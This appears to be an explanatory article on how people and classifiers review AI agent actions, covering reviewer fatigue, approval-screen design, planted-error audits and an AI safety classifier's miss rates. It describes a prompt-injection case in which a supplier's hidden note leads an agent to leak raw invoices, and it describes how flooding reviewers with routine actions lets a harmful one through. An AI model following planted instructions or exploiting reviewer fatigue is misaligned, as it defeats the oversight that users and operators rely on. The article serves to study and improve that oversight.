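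A tool that learns from past approvals can make the problem of rushed or tired review worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. If the tool treats 50 quick approvals as permission to stop asking, later changes will go ahead without approval because a tired reviewer kept approving earlier ones.

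Reviewers can also miss errors simply because errors are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in a visual search when targets appear in 10% or fewer of the images. The shop's errors are a hundred times rarer, at one line in 1,000. At 20 seconds a line, a reviewer would work for more than five and a half hours, on average, before reaching one.

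A reviewer may see the error and still let it pass. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a research review, describes evidence that people on long watches often remain able to detect a target but become less willing to report one. Someone who half-notices that a coat looks small may decide it is probably fine. Adding an "unsure" button that sends the line to a colleague would make it easier to act on such a doubt than offering only "approve" and "reject".

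It is harder to say how long a reviewer can work before attention drops. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found only four earlier studies of the question in real workplaces. In one, radar operators looking for submarines got worse after 30 minutes and those looking for aircraft after 45. Another found no decline among 16 radar operators. The shop therefore has no reliable figure for when its reviewers should stop and would have to measure their performance itself.

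### A screen that does not show the consequence

A rested reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a bad change if the evidence is missing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products and research, found that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line. Previews of what will change usually come only with file edits. Such prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

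*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even seeing the full command is not enough to judge a request. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

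In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
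| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the last screen quoted the user's restriction and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps that proved this. The reviewer had to decide whether the attachment broke the restriction.

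Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The effect of organising them is uncertain, because only the last two screens contain the same facts. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organisation reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of these two screens.

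Better evidence takes longer to read, so 100 decisions would take about 55 minutes with the last screen, compared with 27 with the first. Reviewers also refused more legitimate requests with the last screen, which would be a problem where bad requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were bad and the rates in the table still applied, the last screen would stop about three more bad requests than the first but refuse about 58 more good ones. The rates would probably change in practice, because the participants were unpaid volunteers and half the requests they saw were bad. Reviewers who seldom see a bad request may stop looking for them.

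People can also overlook evidence that is on the screen. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. A log above the request showed that the script sent data to an outside address, but 64.7% of players approved it. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. The game has no untimed version, so the figures can't show whether haste or poor layout caused the misses, but they suggest that a warning in a log is easy to miss.

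For the shop, the reviewer's screen should show the photograph, the supplier's size code and what the code means next to the new category. If a dry run finds that the change would discount 6,200 products, that number should appear directly above the approval button.

The software that writes such a summary can be wrong. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on the summary will probably miss the other 13. The researchers did not test how people respond to a false summary.

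### When more review makes a system less safe

If attention wears down, each item sent to a reviewer can reduce the care left for the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, r, is the chance of recognising a dangerous action after ℓ earlier reviews:

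r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the person catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, r, the share of dangerous actions caught, falls by two percentage points with each review. It reaches 60% after 45 reviews and stays at 20% from 65 onwards.

For example, suppose 10 of 100 actions are dangerous. If the person reviews all 100 in random order, the catch rate r averages about 56%, so they catch between five and six dangerous actions on average. If the guard sends only the 40 actions it rates riskiest, including nine of the dangerous ones, r averages 94% and the person catches between eight and nine. The guard lets one dangerous action through without review, but the person misses far fewer.

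Turan ran the model on a set of 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. With C at 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the person and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% for sending everything. With C at 50, the best policy sent 72% and let through 22%, compared with 39% for sending everything.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. In the simulation with C at 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the person let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that sent 26% did not let it through until there were about 100 routine actions.

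These results come from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, as Turan states, and no people took part. The conclusion that too much review does harm follows largely from the shape of that curve. The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. Shortening the queue might keep such reviewers at 17%, but they would still miss most problems.

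The benefit also depends on the guard holding the right items for review. If the shop sent its reviewer only the lines the AI was unsure about, a person might never check the 40 garments.

### Fewer and larger decisions

A person can approve a whole plan instead of every step. The shop's change set, for example, needs one approval instead of 40,000. The reviewer can then spend an hour on the audit results, the dry run and a set of sample pages. The approval still has to cover the exact locked file, not just the plan in general terms.

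A reviewer who approves many changes at once can also miss a small error. Moving 9,000 products from "Clothing" to "Adult clothing" might look reasonable in a summary, even though 40 of them are for children. Breaking the total down by supplier would show that all 200 garments from one supplier are moving to adult clothing, and a reviewer who knows that the supplier also makes children's clothes might object.

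*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends limiting each reviewer's workload for the items that still need individual review. Automatic rules can handle low-risk changes that are easy to reverse, and people review the rest. If the queue grows beyond what reviewers can handle, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

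If the shop limited each reviewer to four hours of checking a day, one reviewer could check 720 lines a day at 20 seconds a line. The sample of 2,890 lines would then take one reviewer about four days, or four reviewers about one day. Without a limit, one reviewer would face 16 hours of checking and a deadline, and would probably save time by reading less.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. But a long run is weak evidence of carelessness when errors are rare. In the shop's change set, a random batch of 1,000 lines has about a 36% chance of containing no errors, so a careful reviewer would often approve every line.

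### Planted errors

Planting known errors, which can measure how much a sample audit misses, is routine in airport security. *Threat image projection* inserts stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images of real bags. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught the planted item. At many airports, those who miss too many must take more training and pass a test before they can return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

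In a study at a European airport, screeners caught 88% of the planted items. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way. Some items seemed to pass through other objects in the bag, and others lay where no attacker would put them. Screeners may learn to recognise such images, in which case their scores would overstate how many real weapons they would find. Planting an obvious error, such as a coat in a shop's "Garden tools" category, would likewise overstate how many real errors a reviewer of AI-generated changes would catch.

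Planted errors can also show why reviewers miss things. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what a review with enough time and resources finds. The shop could extend this by giving similar planted errors to reviewers in four situations:

- At the usual pace, late in a session, with the usual screen.
- With no time limit.
- At the start of a session.
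- With the photograph and the supplier's code list on the screen.

If only the last group catches the garments, the shop should improve the screen before hiring more reviewers. The groups need to be otherwise similar, and each needs enough planted errors to distinguish a real difference from chance.

Planting errors also makes them less rare in the sample. A sample of 2,890 lines contains about three real errors on average. Adding 100 planted ones takes another 33 minutes at 20 seconds each, and the reviewer then meets an error about every 29 lines instead of every 1,000. It is less certain whether this helps people find the real errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the tendency to miss rare targets "particularly stubborn". *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment that tested several possible remedies,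 including a second searcher and forced slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also caused more false alarms.

The safest way to keep planted lines out of the live catalogue is to add them only to the reviewer's display, not to the locked change set, so that nobody has to remember to take them out.

### Automatic reviewers

Unlike human approvers, software does not get tired. An AI classifier can also judge commands that nobody anticipated, unlike the fixed-rule validators used in some read-only audits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's classifier worked when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

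Actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project skip the classifier. For the others, it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving. It also doesn't see the results of earlier commands, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. It then works in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to blocking the action, without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
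2. If the filter says yes, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and either confirms the block or allows the action.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (of 52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage checks only the actions that the first has blocked, so it can correct false alarms but cannot catch dangerous actions that the first let through. It also sometimes releases a dangerous action. For example, if 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the first stage alone catches about 19 and raises about 850 false alarms. The two stages together catch about 17 and raise about 40 false alarms.

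The 52 cases came from the company's own staff, who had refused the action or found it flagged later. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

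When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. A person is asked only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A team could instead send every blocked action to a person. In the example, that person would read 57 actions instead of 10,000. At 20 seconds each, this would take 19 minutes instead of nearly 56 hours. About 17 of the 57 would be dangerous, so the reviewer would have more reason to stay alert than if dangerous actions were rare.

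The classifier would not catch errors in the shop's garment categories. It assesses whether the user authorised an action and how much damage the action could do, and the shop did ask for new categories. The command that updates 40,000 products would get the same assessment whether or not 40 of the values were wrong.

Anthropic warns that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default on several of its plans, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, says he leaves auto mode when a session can change production infrastructure and checks each command by hand.

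Testers at the company giving this advice missed 86% of dangerous commands, but they were answering a stream of routine requests about a project that was not theirs. Kunsman knows the systems and would have to repair them, so it is reasonable to expect him to catch more, though the study did not test anyone in his position. A team that relies on such a person can plant a few errors among the commands and count how many the reviewer catches.
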